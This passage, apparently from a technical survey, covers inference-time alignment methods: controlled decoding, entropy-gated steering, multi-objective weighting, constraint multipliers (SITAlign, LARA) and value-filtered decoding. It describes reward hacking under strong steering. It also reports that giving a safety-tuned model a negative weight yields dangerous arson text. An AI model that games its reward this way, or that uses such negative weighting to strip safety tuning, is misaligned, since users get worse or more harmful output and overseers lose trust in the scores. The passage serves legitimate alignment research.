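The results for different block sizes support this explanation. On helpfulness and harmlessness, the trade-off generally improved as blocks got longer, up to 32 tokens, the longest size tested. Mudgal and colleagues didn't try longer blocks because the efficiency advantage over best-of-N would have disappeared. Steering for helpfulness and harmlessness also made replies longer, and a penalty that kept the length unchanged lowered the win rate.

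Fine-tuning and blockwise control worked well together. With eight samples per block, a DPO-tuned model gave a trade-off similar to that of the original model with 32. The total divergence was about 5 nats, half of it from the fine-tuning.

These results are old and come from a small model, but best-of-N still outperformed token-level steering in Chittepu and colleagues' 2026 tests.

### Steering only where the model is unsure

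If every token had the same spread of values as in the toy example, steering at λ = 2 would use up 10 nats in about 60 tokens. But most tokens don't need steering. For example, after "the United", a model writing about America will almost certainly continue with "States", whatever the objective.

Hu and colleagues' method, Sparse Inference-time Alignment, therefore applies the formula only when the base model is unsure what comes next. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

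H = −Σ p(z) · ln p(z)

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. The best threshold was usually around 1.0. The toy example has an entropy of 1.14, so the method would steer the choice of token. If the four probabilities were 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy would be 0.43, and the method would leave the choice to the base model.

Hu and colleagues compared this test with three alternatives. Choosing positions at random did worse, so the benefit doesn't come merely from steering less. Steering only the opening tokens worked fairly well on harmful requests but poorly on general ones. A test based on how far back the model's attention reached gave inconsistent results.

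They then had GPT-4o rate responses from 1 to 10, using 100 harmful requests and 100 general instructions.

| Base model and test | No steering | Every token | Selected tokens | Maker's fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
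| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

On general instructions, steering only selected tokens beat steering every token for all three models, but only Qwen3-4B gained much. On harmful requests, steering every token was slightly better for two of the three. The saving in computation from selective steering is therefore more certain than the gain in quality.

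Steering also couldn't make up for a weak base model. Llama-3.2-3B stayed well behind its fine-tuned version, and Hu and colleagues attribute much of the gap to poor fluency, including repeated text and text copied from the prompt.

The same threshold selects more tokens for some objectives than for others. Harmful requests made the models less certain, so the method steered a larger share of tokens in responses to them.

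Entropy is still a rough guide to where steering is needed, because a model can be confident about a token that leads to a bad response, and this method would leave that token alone. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens have large effects later.

Intervening too rarely also hurts results. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* also acts where the model is uncertain, but inserts tokens chosen with the help of the reward model. Its tests used harmful requests where an attacker had already written the start of the reply. When a higher entropy threshold cut the share of inserted tokens from 9.7% to 3.1%, the attacks' success rate rose from 26% to 38%.

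### Over-steering and reward hacking

Wang and colleagues distinguish two failures that too high a λ can cause, based on what happens to the reward. In over-steering, the decoder moves so far from the base model that the text degenerates and the reward falls. In reward hacking, the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure gets worse, so anyone tracking only the reward will mistake the failure for success.

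Wang and colleagues produced reward hacking with ARGS, which applies a full-response reward model to unfinished text. They steered Qwen3-8B at strengths of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on 1,000 prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They then used GPT-4 to compare 300 of the responses with the base model's.

At a strength of 0.5, ARGS showed no sign of reward hacking. At higher strengths, the average reward rose but the win-tie rate dropped below 40%. Ties count in favour of ARGS, so GPT-4 must have preferred the unsteered response more than 60% of the time.

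Capping the reward for each token at 5 or 2 lowered the average reward, but GPT-4 judged the responses better at high strengths. With the cap of 2, reward hacking didn't appear at any strength tested.

This is because, under the formula, steering can change the odds between two tokens by a factor of at most exp(λB) when scores run from 0 to B. At λ = 2, that factor is about 55 if scores are capped at 2 and about 22,000 if they are capped at 5. Capping scores and lowering λ both limit how far the scorer can override the base model.

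A cap also makes all scores above it equal. In another test by Wang and colleagues, controlled decoding raised the average reward from 2.95 to 3.10 without a cap but only to 2.96 with one. They instead reshape the reward around a threshold.

If the reward falls even at the weakest steering strengths, the cause is probably a poor scorer rather than over-steering. The reward fell this way with Wang and colleagues' value function for Llama3-8B-Instruct. In such cases, lowering λ further would only return the output to the base model's.

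Best-of-N can also lead to reward hacking, because a larger N selects more strongly for a high score from the reward model. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* reports that raising N from 2 to 48 on a set of exam questions kept increasing the reward, while accuracy rose and then fell.

### Choosing λ

Because λ depends on the scorer, the base model and the decoding method, a developer has to find it by trial:

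1. Set aside prompts from the intended use that played no part in training the scorer.
2. Generate responses with λ at zero and then at several increasing strengths. A sensible starting point is one divided by the usual gap between a good and a bad score.
3. For each strength, record the average reward, the KL divergence and a quality measure that the decoder doesn't use.
4. Plot the reward and the quality measure against the KL divergence.
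5. Find where the quality measure stops rising with the reward, choose a λ below that point and test a few values near it.

The KL divergence is easy to estimate during decoding. For each token it draws, the software computes ln(q/p), where q is the token's controlled probability and p is its base probability. It adds these values up over the response, and the developer averages the totals over many responses. Plotting against KL divergence also allows a fair comparison between methods whose strength settings use different scales.

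In Wang and colleagues' sweep, this procedure would select 0.5, and the next step would be to try values between 0.5 and 1.0. With 300 comparisons, a win-tie rate near 50% has a margin of error of almost six percentage points. If the comparisons can't distinguish two strengths, the weaker one is safer.

The quality measure should be independent of the scorer, but a second reward model may reward different qualities. Wang and colleagues had three reward models rank the same ten responses to each prompt. One pair of models disagreed about which of two responses was better in 40.3% of comparisons, and ranked the same response first for only 19.7% of prompts. Another pair disagreed in 31.0% of comparisons and ranked the same response first for 35.7% of prompts. If a second reward model's score falls as λ rises, the cause could be reward hacking or only a difference in what the two models reward,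 and someone should read a sample of the responses to find out.

The developer should tune λ together with the share of tokens steered. Hu and colleagues found that raising the strength sometimes made the Qwen models much worse on general instructions when they steered every token, but higher strengths worked better when they steered only the uncertain tokens.

One value of λ can also be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), a paper on image generators, sets a target for the average reward and uses the smallest strength that reaches it for each prompt. This gives the distribution closest to the base model among all those that meet the target. The same mathematics applies to tokens. In the toy example, reaching an average of 0.70 takes a λ of about 2.9 and puts the distribution 0.34 nats from the base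 model, while a prefix that already averages 0.75 needs no steering. The difficulty for text is estimating these averages for every new prompt.

### Running costs

Calling the scorer is usually what makes token-level control slow. Wang and colleagues report an average of 14.05 seconds per response for ARGS, about half of what they measured in a separate timing on 50 prompts, so the figure depends on the conditions even within one study.

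*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* has a more useful comparison, because it measures both time and quality. Each method used Llama 3.1 8B to answer 100 prompts about helpfulness, in replies of at most 150 tokens. ARGS and best-of-64 took about the same time, 211.6 and 200.7 minutes, but best-of-64 improved the replies' average rating from Gemini 2.5 Pro about seven times as much. The rating was 8.03 for the unsteered model, 8.12 for ARGS and 8.67 for best-of-64.

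Methods that intervene rarely have a speed advantage on longer responses. On 100 harder exam questions, ARGS took 1,455 minutes, best-of-64 took 1,293 and the paper's own method took 367.

Hu and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates at every token, with a scorer as large as the base model, takes about ten times as much compute as ordinary decoding. Steering only 20% of tokens takes about two times as much. In most of their tests, this matched best-of-8, which takes about eight times as much. (Their count seems to leave out the base model's own compute, so the figure for steering 20% of tokens may be closer to three times.) A smaller scorer reduces the compute further. GenARM, from Xu and colleagues, avoids most of the scoring compute because it needs only one pass through the reward model per token, however many candidates there are.

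A separate scorer also takes up memory. Hu and colleagues combined their method with best-of-N and compared it with best-of-N alone at the same quality. With Qwen3-4B, sampling time fell from 85.4 to 9.1 seconds, but memory use rose from 8.6 to 19.7 gigabytes.

Methods that use the same total computation can make a user wait for different lengths of time. A token-level controller can show each token as soon as it's chosen. Blockwise control has to finish a block first, and best-of-N has to finish every candidate. For a long essay, a user may prefer blockwise control with six samples to best-of-6, even though both generate the same amount of text.

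## Handling several objectives: weights and minimum levels

Steering towards one objective can make another worse. Suppose the decoder in the toy example reweights tokens by expected helpfulness alone, at λ = 2. This raises average helpfulness from 0.74 to 0.80, but it also raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.65 and lowers the chance of an acceptable response from 0.46 to 0.37. A user who wants both qualities can weight each one, or can ask for as much helpfulness as possible while keeping acceptability at or above a minimum level.

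### Adding the scores together

With weights, a sum replaces the single score in the reweighting formula. Write h(z) for the expected helpfulness after token z and w for the weight on acceptability:

q(z) ∝ p(z) · exp( λ · [ (1 − w) · h(z) + w · V(z) ] )

With equal weights and λ = 2, the four probabilities become 0.45, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.05. Average helpfulness is 0.72 and average V is 0.49, both close to the base model's figures, because the two objectives conflict and their effects largely cancel.

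Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, do something similar without a scorer. Their method, MOD, starts with several versions of a model, each fine-tuned for one objective, and multiplies their token probabilities together:

q(z) ∝ p₁(z)^w₁ · p₂(z)^w₂ · …

The weights add up to one. In practice, the software takes a weighted average of the models' logits.

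Multiplying the versions works because fine-tuning a model for reward r₁ with a KL penalty ideally gives each response a probability proportional to p · exp(λr₁), where p is its probability before fine-tuning. When MOD raises each version's probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results, the copies of p combine into a single p and the exponents add up to λ(w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …). Fine-tuning on the weighted sum of rewards would have produced the same model, so a user can change the weights at every request without more training.

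In the toy example, a version tuned for helpfulness would have probabilities of 0.65, 0.26, 0.07 and 0.02, and one tuned for acceptability would have 0.25, 0.33, 0.30 and 0.11. Combining them as a product with equal weights gives the 0.45, 0.33, 0.17 and 0.05 above. MOD takes the most likely token instead of sampling, so it would choose A.

The argument is exact only for whole responses and perfectly tuned models, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding token by token may lower quality. MOD also needs a fine-tuned model for every objective, and these models must share a vocabulary and run at the same time.

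When MOD combined three versions of Llama 2 7B, tuned for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively, its overall reward at equal weights was 12.8% higher than that of a single model made by averaging the three models' parameters. For harmlessness and humour together, MOD did worse than retraining the model for each choice of weights, which takes far more computation.

Shi and colleagues also combined three existing models: a 7-billion-parameter model tuned for code and two 13-billion-parameter models, one tuned for safety and the other for general quality. Higher is better in every column except toxic output.

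| Model or weights (code, safety, general) | General reasoning | School maths | Code | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code model alone | 49.1 | 33.0 | 41.7 | 5.0 |
| Safety model alone | 48.3 | 45.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| General model alone | 49.4 | 49.5 | 27.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 55.7 | 48.5 | 22.0 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 55.0 | 49.0 | 35.4 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 53.0 | 44.0 | 45.1 | 0.58 |

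The last combination wrote better code than the code model and almost never produced toxic text. But with equal weights, the three models together wrote worse code than any of them did alone, which a user could hardly have predicted.

Weights can be negative. Shi and colleagues gave a model tuned for helpfulness a weight of 5 and one tuned for harmlessness a weight of −4. The harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and when asked about arson, the combined model wrote enthusiastically about house fires. Anyone who can run a safety-tuned model alongside another version can therefore make the output more dangerous by giving the safety-tuned model a negative weight.

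### Protecting the worst-served objective

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, point out that the right weights are often unknown. Their method, Robust Multi-Objective Decoding or RMOD, calculates them by treating decoding as a game between two players. One player sets the weights to make the total score as low as possible, and the other sets the token probabilities to make it as high as possible:

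max over q, min over w:  λ · Σᵢ wᵢ · Vᵢ(q) − KL(q ‖ p)

Vᵢ(q) is the average value for objective i under the controlled probabilities. The total is lowest when all the weight is on the objective with the lowest average, so the second player has to improve whichever objective is doing worst.

The mathematics allows the two players to move in either order. If the weights come first, the best reply is the usual reweighting formula with a weighted sum as its score. Substituting that reply leaves a problem with only the weights as unknowns:

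minimise over w:  ln Σ p(z) · exp( λ · Σᵢ wᵢ · Vᵢ(z) )

This function is convex, so any local minimum is also the global minimum. At the solution, objectives with a positive weight have the same average, and any objective with zero weight has an average at least as high. In the toy example with λ = 2, acceptability gets a weight of 0.97, and both averages are 0.62.

To save time, RMOD uses blockwise control, with 16 continuations of 16 tokens each and a prefix scorer for every objective. For each block, it starts with equal weights and shifts weight over several rounds towards the objectives that are doing worst. It then keeps the continuation with the highest weighted score.

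Son and colleagues tested this on Gemma 2 2B with prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They counted a response as a win if the lower of its two scores beat the lower score of the base model's response to the same prompt. When GPT-4o was the judge, RMOD won 59.1% of the time and blockwise control with equal weights won 57.6%. On 1,024 test prompts, a gap of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance. When reward models were the judges, RMOD led other decoding methods by up to 20%, but its prefix scorers had learned to predict those same models' scores.

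Finding the weights adds little time. RMOD needed 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, compared with 3.14 for ordinary blockwise control, though best-of-16 needed only 1.0. Fine-tuning the base model on RMOD's responses kept most of the benefit, with a win rate of 57.9%. The fine-tuned model ran at the base model's speed of 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens. When Son and colleagues increased the number of objectives to ten, RMOD stayed ahead of equal weights, but the worst-served objective did worse under both methods.

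RMOD relies on the scores for different objectives being comparable. If helpfulness in the toy example ran from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, its average would always be higher than acceptability's, so acceptability would get all the weight. For one dataset, Son and colleagues used each reward's mean and spread to put them all on a common scale. This makes the calculation possible but assumes that an average score for honesty is as good as an average score for safety.

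RMOD also has no level at which an objective counts as good enough. If a reply scores well on safety and slightly worse on humour, RMOD prioritises humour, even if the user didn't ask for it.

### Why weights are hard to choose

The same weight can have very different effects depending on the range of the scores it multiplies. The harmlessness reward model used in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* gives scores between −36 and 0. A user who considers harmlessness and helpfulness equally important might give this score the same weight as a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, but harmlessness would then decide almost every choice.

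The same weights also have different effects at different prefixes. With equal weights and λ = 2, average V in the toy example is 0.49. If the four tokens have the same scores at another prefix but the base probabilities are reversed, so that D has 0.50 and A has 0.05, the same weights give an average V of 0.85. A user who wanted an average of 0.70 would get too little at the first prefix and more than they asked for at the second.

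The effect of the weights also depends on the steering strength. At λ = 2, no choice of w raises average V to 0.70 in the original example, because even putting all the weight on acceptability gives only 0.63. The user would have to raise λ as well, but couldn't tell this from the weights.

Shi and colleagues suggest that developers try many weights on test prompts and keep the best. Son and colleagues object that weights chosen this way may fail when real prompts differ from the test prompts. They also cite evidence that a person's group membership doesn't reliably predict what that person wants.

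More elaborate methods still require the user to supply the weights. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, argue that adding scores together can hide conflicts between objectives. Their method, CAGE, borrows a model from economics in which several parties pay one agent to act in their interests. Each objective is modelled as a party, and the user's weight for it limits its payments to influence the next token. They prove that the result maximises the user's weighted sum, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model and a further penalty for making any token much rarer than it was. *UniARM* (2026) replaces separate reward models with a single one, but it still takes the user's mix of preferences as an input.

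### Holding an objective to a minimum

People often find it easier to say what is good enough than to put a price on it. The alternative to weights is therefore to maximise one objective and set a threshold (c) for the others. In the toy example, the decoder would look for the token probabilities that solve

maximise λ · Σ q(z) · h(z) − KL(q ‖ p), subject to Σ q(z) · V(z) ≥ c

The standard way to solve such a problem is to turn the requirement into part of the score. We multiply the amount by which average V exceeds c by λ and by a number μ, the multiplier, and add the result to the objective:

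J(q) = λ · Σ q(z) · [ h(z) + μV(z) ] − KL(q ‖ p) − λμc

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the rest is the single-objective problem from before, with h + μV as the score. Its solution is

q(z) ∝ p(z) · exp( λ · [ h(z) + μV(z) ] )

If steering for helpfulness alone already meets the minimum, μ is zero. Otherwise, μ is the value at which average V is exactly c. No other probabilities that meet the minimum can then do better on helpfulness and divergence combined. They would get at least as much from the μV term as this solution does, so doing better on the other terms would give them a higher J, which is impossible because this solution already has the highest J.

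The software can find μ by binary search because average V never falls as μ rises. The rate of increase is λ times the variance of V under the controlled probabilities, and a variance can't be negative. Suppose the minimum is 0.70. A μ of 2 gives an average V of 0.67 and a μ of 3 gives 0.78, so the software tries 2.5 next and keeps halving the interval until it reaches about 2.26.

| μ | Average V | Average helpfulness | Probability of A | KL divergence (nats) |
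|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| 2.26 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 0.95 |

Meeting the minimum lowers average helpfulness from 0.80 to 0.56. The multiplier μ also gives the further loss from raising the minimum. At a μ of 2.26, raising it by another 0.01 reduces helpfulness by about 0.023, if each extra nat of divergence counts as a loss of 1/λ of helpfulness.

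μ grows without limit as the minimum approaches the highest V of any available token. In the example, that value is 0.95, so a minimum of 0.96 is impossible.

Setting a minimum of this kind still amounts to using a weighted sum. For example, μ = 2.26 at λ = 2 gives the same probabilities as weights of 0.31 on helpfulness and 0.69 on acceptability at a strength of 6.5. With a minimum, however, the user states the result they want, and the software works out the weights and strength that produce it.

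The minimum also applies only to the average, so good responses can offset bad ones. The decoder chooses A 14% of the time, and four in five of the responses that follow A are unacceptable.

Weighted sums have another limit, which Banerjee and colleagues mention in arguing that they can't enforce strict safety rules. Suppose a decoder has to pick one of three finished responses:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety |
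|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

A user who wants the most helpful response with a safety score of at least 0.65 should get response 2. No weights rank it first, because it beats response 1 only if the weight on safety is above 0.6 and beats response 3 only if that weight is below 0.43. A multiplier can't select it either, because alternating between responses 1 and 3 gives the same average helpfulness and a higher average safety score. Selecting response 2 requires a rule that checks each response's safety score separately.

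### SITAlign: a new multiplier at every token

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* bases its method, SITAlign, on Herbert Simon's theory that people rarely try to get the best of everything. They pursue their main goal and accept whatever is good enough on the rest. SITAlign solves the constrained problem again at every token:

1. It takes the ten tokens that the base model considers most likely.
2. For each token and each objective, it has a model complete the response, and a reward model scores the result.
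3. It uses these scores to estimate a multiplier for every secondary objective.
4. It reweights the ten tokens by the main score plus each secondary score times its multiplier, and draws the next token.

The second step uses the Transfer Q method of Chakraborty and colleagues, in which a model already tuned for an objective generates the completion. With two objectives and ten candidates, SITAlign may need 20 completions to choose one token.

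The third step avoids the search for μ, which the researchers consider too slow to run at every token. They replace the function that the search would minimise with a quadratic curve, whose lowest point has a simple formula. In the toy example, a curve fitted at μ = 0 gives

μ ≈ (c − average V) / (λ · variance of V) = (0.70 − 0.37) / (2 × 0.059) = 2.8

The correct value is 2.26, so the estimate is too high, and average V is 0.76 instead of 0.70. This reduces helpfulness somewhat but still meets the minimum. In other cases the estimate could be too low.

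The formula printed in the paper is rougher than this. The exact function contains the logarithm of Z, the total used for rescaling, but the derivation fits the curve to Z itself, so the formula uses the average of V² instead of the variance. In the toy example with λ = 1, applying the printed formula to acceptability alone gives a μ of 0.81, while the correct value is about 3.7. With a μ of 0.81, average V reaches only 0.47. The experiments might not have revealed such an error, because the researchers chose thresholds by looking at the results each one produced.

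The paper also proves two bounds on SITAlign's error in J. Because J combines the main objective with the requirements, a small error in J doesn't prove that the decoder met every minimum.

- **Error from the estimated values.** This bound assumes that the multipliers are exactly right. It is small if the best possible controlled model is close to the base model.
- **Error from the estimated multipliers.** This bound grows with the size of the largest multiplier and with the thresholds. Its proof assumes only that the estimate is no further from the correct multiplier than that largest size. The bound would therefore be the same for a much worse estimate, and it doesn't show that the quadratic curve is accurate.

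The experiments are more informative. They cover three tasks:

| Main objective | Objective held to a minimum | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Zephyr 7B |
| Helpfulness | Humour | MPT 7B Chat |
| Summary quality | Faithfulness to the source | Minotaur 7B |

GPT-4 compared each method's responses with those of a baseline model. SITAlign had a higher win-tie rate than MOD on the main objective in all three tasks. With harmlessness as the secondary objective, its helpfulness rate was 22.3% higher, though the paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative gain. With humour as the secondary objective, the improvement was about 10%.

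One example of the extra helpfulness is SITAlign's response to a question about what tools would be needed to dismember a body. The response declined to answer but suggested asking a funeral director or medical examiner about legal ways to deal with human remains. MOD's response was a plain refusal.

MOD did better than SITAlign on the secondary objectives, so the comparison doesn't prove that minimum levels work better than weights. With less weight on harmlessness, MOD would probably have been more helpful. A fairer test would adjust MOD's weights until both methods were equally harmless and then compare their helpfulness.

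The experiments also didn't measure how many responses were acceptable. The researchers required a win-tie rate of 50% on the secondary objective, meaning GPT-4 had to rate half of the responses at least as harmless as the baseline's. If the baseline answered every prompt dangerously, a decoder that changed nothing would tie every time and score 100%. A user who wants 90% of responses to be above a safety threshold would need to count the responses above it.

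### LARA: one multiplier for all prompts

Chittepu and colleagues calculate the multiplier once, before anyone uses the system. Their method, LARA, has a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm, and it limits the average cost over all prompts. Since a higher cost is worse, the combined score subtracts it:

score(x, y) = r(x, y) − μ · c(x, y)

Here c(x, y) is the cost of response y to prompt x. Any existing decoding method can use this score in place of an ordinary reward.

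To find μ, the software has the base model write 20 responses to each of 2,000 calibration prompts, and the two models score them all. It can then calculate the average cost for any value of μ by reweighting these responses by exp(λ · score), without generating new text. Average cost never rises as μ rises, so binary search works here as well.

Suppose one prompt has three responses, λ is 1 and the average cost must be at most zero.

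| Response | Reward | Cost | Probability at μ = 0 | Probability at μ = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 0.09 | 0.38 |

At μ = 0, the average cost is about 2.5, mostly because of the first response. At μ = 0.45 it is almost exactly zero, so the search stops there.

A different sample of 2,000 prompts would give a slightly different μ. Chittepu and colleagues therefore recalculated μ on 10,000 random resamples of the calibration set, which took about two minutes, and used a value higher than 97.5% of the results. This makes the system slightly safer than the limit requires.

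They also prove that the estimate approaches the correct μ as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the proof is little help in deciding how many are enough. With rewards and costs between −5 and 5, a maximum μ of 2, and λ equal to 1, the bound contains a factor of about ten trillion, which 20 responses per prompt can't offset.

### Where LARA is exact, and where it is a rule of thumb

The calculation is exact for a system that samples whole responses with the reweighted probabilities. Best-of-N is close to this but always takes the highest-scoring response. In the example above, it would choose response 2 (cost 0) at μ = 0.45 and response 3 (cost −2) at μ = 0.55, never a mix of the two. Over many prompts these jumps tend to average out, so the limit can still hold reasonably well.

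Chittepu and colleagues advise making N at least as large as the number of responses per prompt in the calibration set. With fewer candidates, best-of-N can't move as far from the base model as assumed in the calculation, and μ would be too high.

Chittepu and colleagues call μ a principled heuristic for token-level decoders, because these decoders only approximate the whole-response rule. The limit may therefore not hold, and a developer has to measure whether responses stay within it.

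When every prompt uses the same multiplier, some prompts can also fall well below the standard that others exceed. Suppose half of all prompts lead to the toy prefix and half to the version with reversed base probabilities. The user wants an average V of at least 0.70, and λ is 2.

| Method | Average V, original prefix | Average V, reversed prefix | Average V overall | Helpfulness overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
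| A separate μ for each prefix (2.26 and 0) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| One μ for both (1.17) | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

With a single multiplier, the overall average is exactly 0.70 and helpfulness is slightly higher. But 46% of responses from the original prefix are unacceptable, compared with 30% when each prefix has its own multiplier. A company that wants to limit total harm might accept this, but a user whose questions mostly lead to the original prefix would be worse off, and LARA's average wouldn't show it.

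SITAlign avoids this in principle because it sets the minimum separately at every prefix. However, it has to estimate each multiplier from a few completions, whereas LARA estimates one number from 40,000 scored responses. SITAlign's minimum can also be impossible to meet at some prefixes. If a response has already gone wrong and no candidate has a V above 0.3, no multiplier can produce an average of 0.70.

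### LARA's results

Chittepu and colleagues first checked that the multiplier kept the cost within the limit. They used best-of-20 with Llama 3.2 3B and set a cost limit of −4. LARA set μ to about 0.6, which gave an average cost of −4.13. Smaller multipliers exceeded the limit, and larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. The same pattern appeared with Qwen 2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

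Tightening the limit raised μ sharply, from about 1.7 at a limit of −4.25 to 17.4 at −4.5. At −4.5, the score therefore depended almost entirely on harm. This base model could not meet a limit of −5.

They then compared several methods on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, a dataset of questions that often invite harmful answers. Reward and cost models that had played no part in the decoding scored the responses. Among the methods that leave the base model's weights fixed, best-of-N with LARA's multiplier had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. With μ at zero, best-of-N produced very harmful responses. Raising μ to 2.0 made responses less helpful and only slightly safer.

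Best-of-N was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. SafeDPO fine-tunes a model on preference data adjusted for safety. Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model with the same kind of constraint that LARA applies during decoding, did best overall.

Among the token-level methods, CD-Q was the most harmless according to the separate reward and cost models and the strongest overall according to GPT-4o-mini. Its responses became steadily safer as the multiplier μ rose, so μ still works as a control for a token-level decoder, even without a guarantee.

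GPT-4o-mini's ratings of best-of-N hardly changed with μ, though the separate models' ratings changed a lot. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4o-mini, whose ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness tended to rise and fall together.

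## Refusing tokens and passages that fall below a threshold

A multiplier can raise the average score to the required minimum while some individual choices still score far below it. The alternative is to check each token or short passage separately and refuse any that scores below the threshold (c).

### Value-filtered decoding, step by step

Einbinder and colleagues call their version value-filtered decoding. For each new token, the software goes through these steps:

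1. Draw a candidate from the base model's probabilities and estimate V with that candidate added to the prefix.
2. If V is at least c, keep the candidate and move on.
3. Otherwise, draw 39 more candidates and keep the first one whose V reaches c.
4. If none of them does, keep the candidate with the highest V.

The first candidate to pass is an exact sample from the base model's distribution with the low-value tokens removed and the rest rescaled. The software therefore never has to score the whole vocabulary, and if the first candidate passes, it calls the scorer only once. On one dataset, decoding ran at about 69 tokens a second at the mildest setting and 45 at the strictest.

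*Token-level Accept or Reject* (2025) describes a similar method, in which a small model accepts or rejects each candidate token. The method removes each rejected token from the candidate list, whereas value-filtered decoding can draw the same bad token several times.

The fourth step, the fallback, keeps the response going but can add a token whose V is below c. If c is 0.92 in the toy example, only D passes. Forty draws will miss D 13% of the time, and the software will then almost always take C. If c is 0.96, no token passes, so the software uses the fallback for every choice.

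In most of Einbinder and colleagues' tests, the software fell back in fewer than one response in ten. At the strictest setting on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, it fell back in about 70% of responses. Raising the number of candidates from 10 to 80 made no difference at that setting, which suggests that the model gave almost no probability to any token that would have passed.

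### Filtering and reweighting on the same four tokens

With c at 0.5, the filter removes A. Reweighting reaches the same average V at a steering strength (λ) of about 3.3.

| | Base model | Filter, c = 0.5 | Reweighting, λ = 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.50 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Probability of B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Probability of C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Probability of D | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
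| Average V | 0.46 | 0.725 | 0.725 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Expected helpfulness | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

Reweighting has the smaller divergence because it gives the closest distribution with that average. The filter gives the closest distribution that assigns no probability to tokens scoring below 0.5, a stricter requirement. The filter is still slightly more helpful here because it moves much of A's probability to B, the second most helpful token.

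If the base model finishes the response alone, both methods fail 27.5% of the time, so leaving 13% on A doesn't change the failure rate. It matters if the controller keeps working, because most of the likely continuations after A are bad and the controller has more to correct in later steps.

The filter's divergence is −ln Z, where Z is the total probability of the tokens that pass. In the table Z is 0.5, which gives 0.69 nats. If 99% of the probability passes, the divergence is 0.01 nats, and if every token passes it is zero. Reweighting at a fixed λ can still add divergence when every token passes. If the four tokens kept their base probabilities but had values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the filter would change nothing, while reweighting at λ = 3.3 would add 0.05 nats, or 10 nats over 200 such tokens.

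Filtering therefore suits objectives that divide text into acceptable and unacceptable, when most of the base model's output is already acceptable and the user wants it left alone. Reweighting is better for graded qualities such as warmth or clarity, because a filter treats a V of 0.51 and one of 0.95 as equally good. In the table, the filter doubles the probability of B even though four in ten of the responses that follow B are unacceptable.

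### What an exact filter would guarantee

Einbinder and colleagues prove that filtering can't lower the expected safety of a response if V is exact. The proof works backwards from the end. Write V_f for the chance of a safe ending when the filter stays on. For a finished response, V_f and V are equal, because there is nothing left to write. One token earlier,

V_f(prefix) = average of V_f over the tokens that pass
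≥ average of V over the tokens that pass
≥ average of V over all tokens = V(prefix)

The second line follows from the result already proved for the later position. The third holds because dropping the lowest values can't reduce an average. In the toy example, dropping them raises the average from 0.46 to 0.725. Repeating the argument one token at a time extends it back to the start of the response.

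The paper also gives a lower bound of c on the probability that a prefix accepted by the filter ends safely. When the reward is either 1 or 0, the ideal filter ensures that every finished response is safe, because the token that completes an unsafe response has a V of zero and any threshold above zero blocks it. The filter also can't run out of acceptable tokens partway through a response. If a prefix has a V of at least c, its next tokens average that same value, so at least one of them must reach c. The exception is the first token, where it's possible that no token passes.

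The fallback removes the floor, but the first guarantee still holds: expected safety can't fall. The software first draws a token that the base model could have written anyway, and replaces it only if it fails, and then only with a token of equal or higher V. But once a fallback has put the response below c, later tokens may not bring it back. A developer who needs the floor could have the software stop at that point and return a standard refusal.

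### Errors near the threshold

In practice, estimates of V are inexact, but an error changes a filter's output only if it moves a token across the threshold. In the toy example with c at 0.5, the token closest to the threshold is B, at 0.6. If no estimate is off by more than 0.1, every token stays on the correct side and the output doesn't change. Reweighting at λ = 3.3 responds to any error, and errors of that size could shift up to 16% of the probability from some tokens to others.

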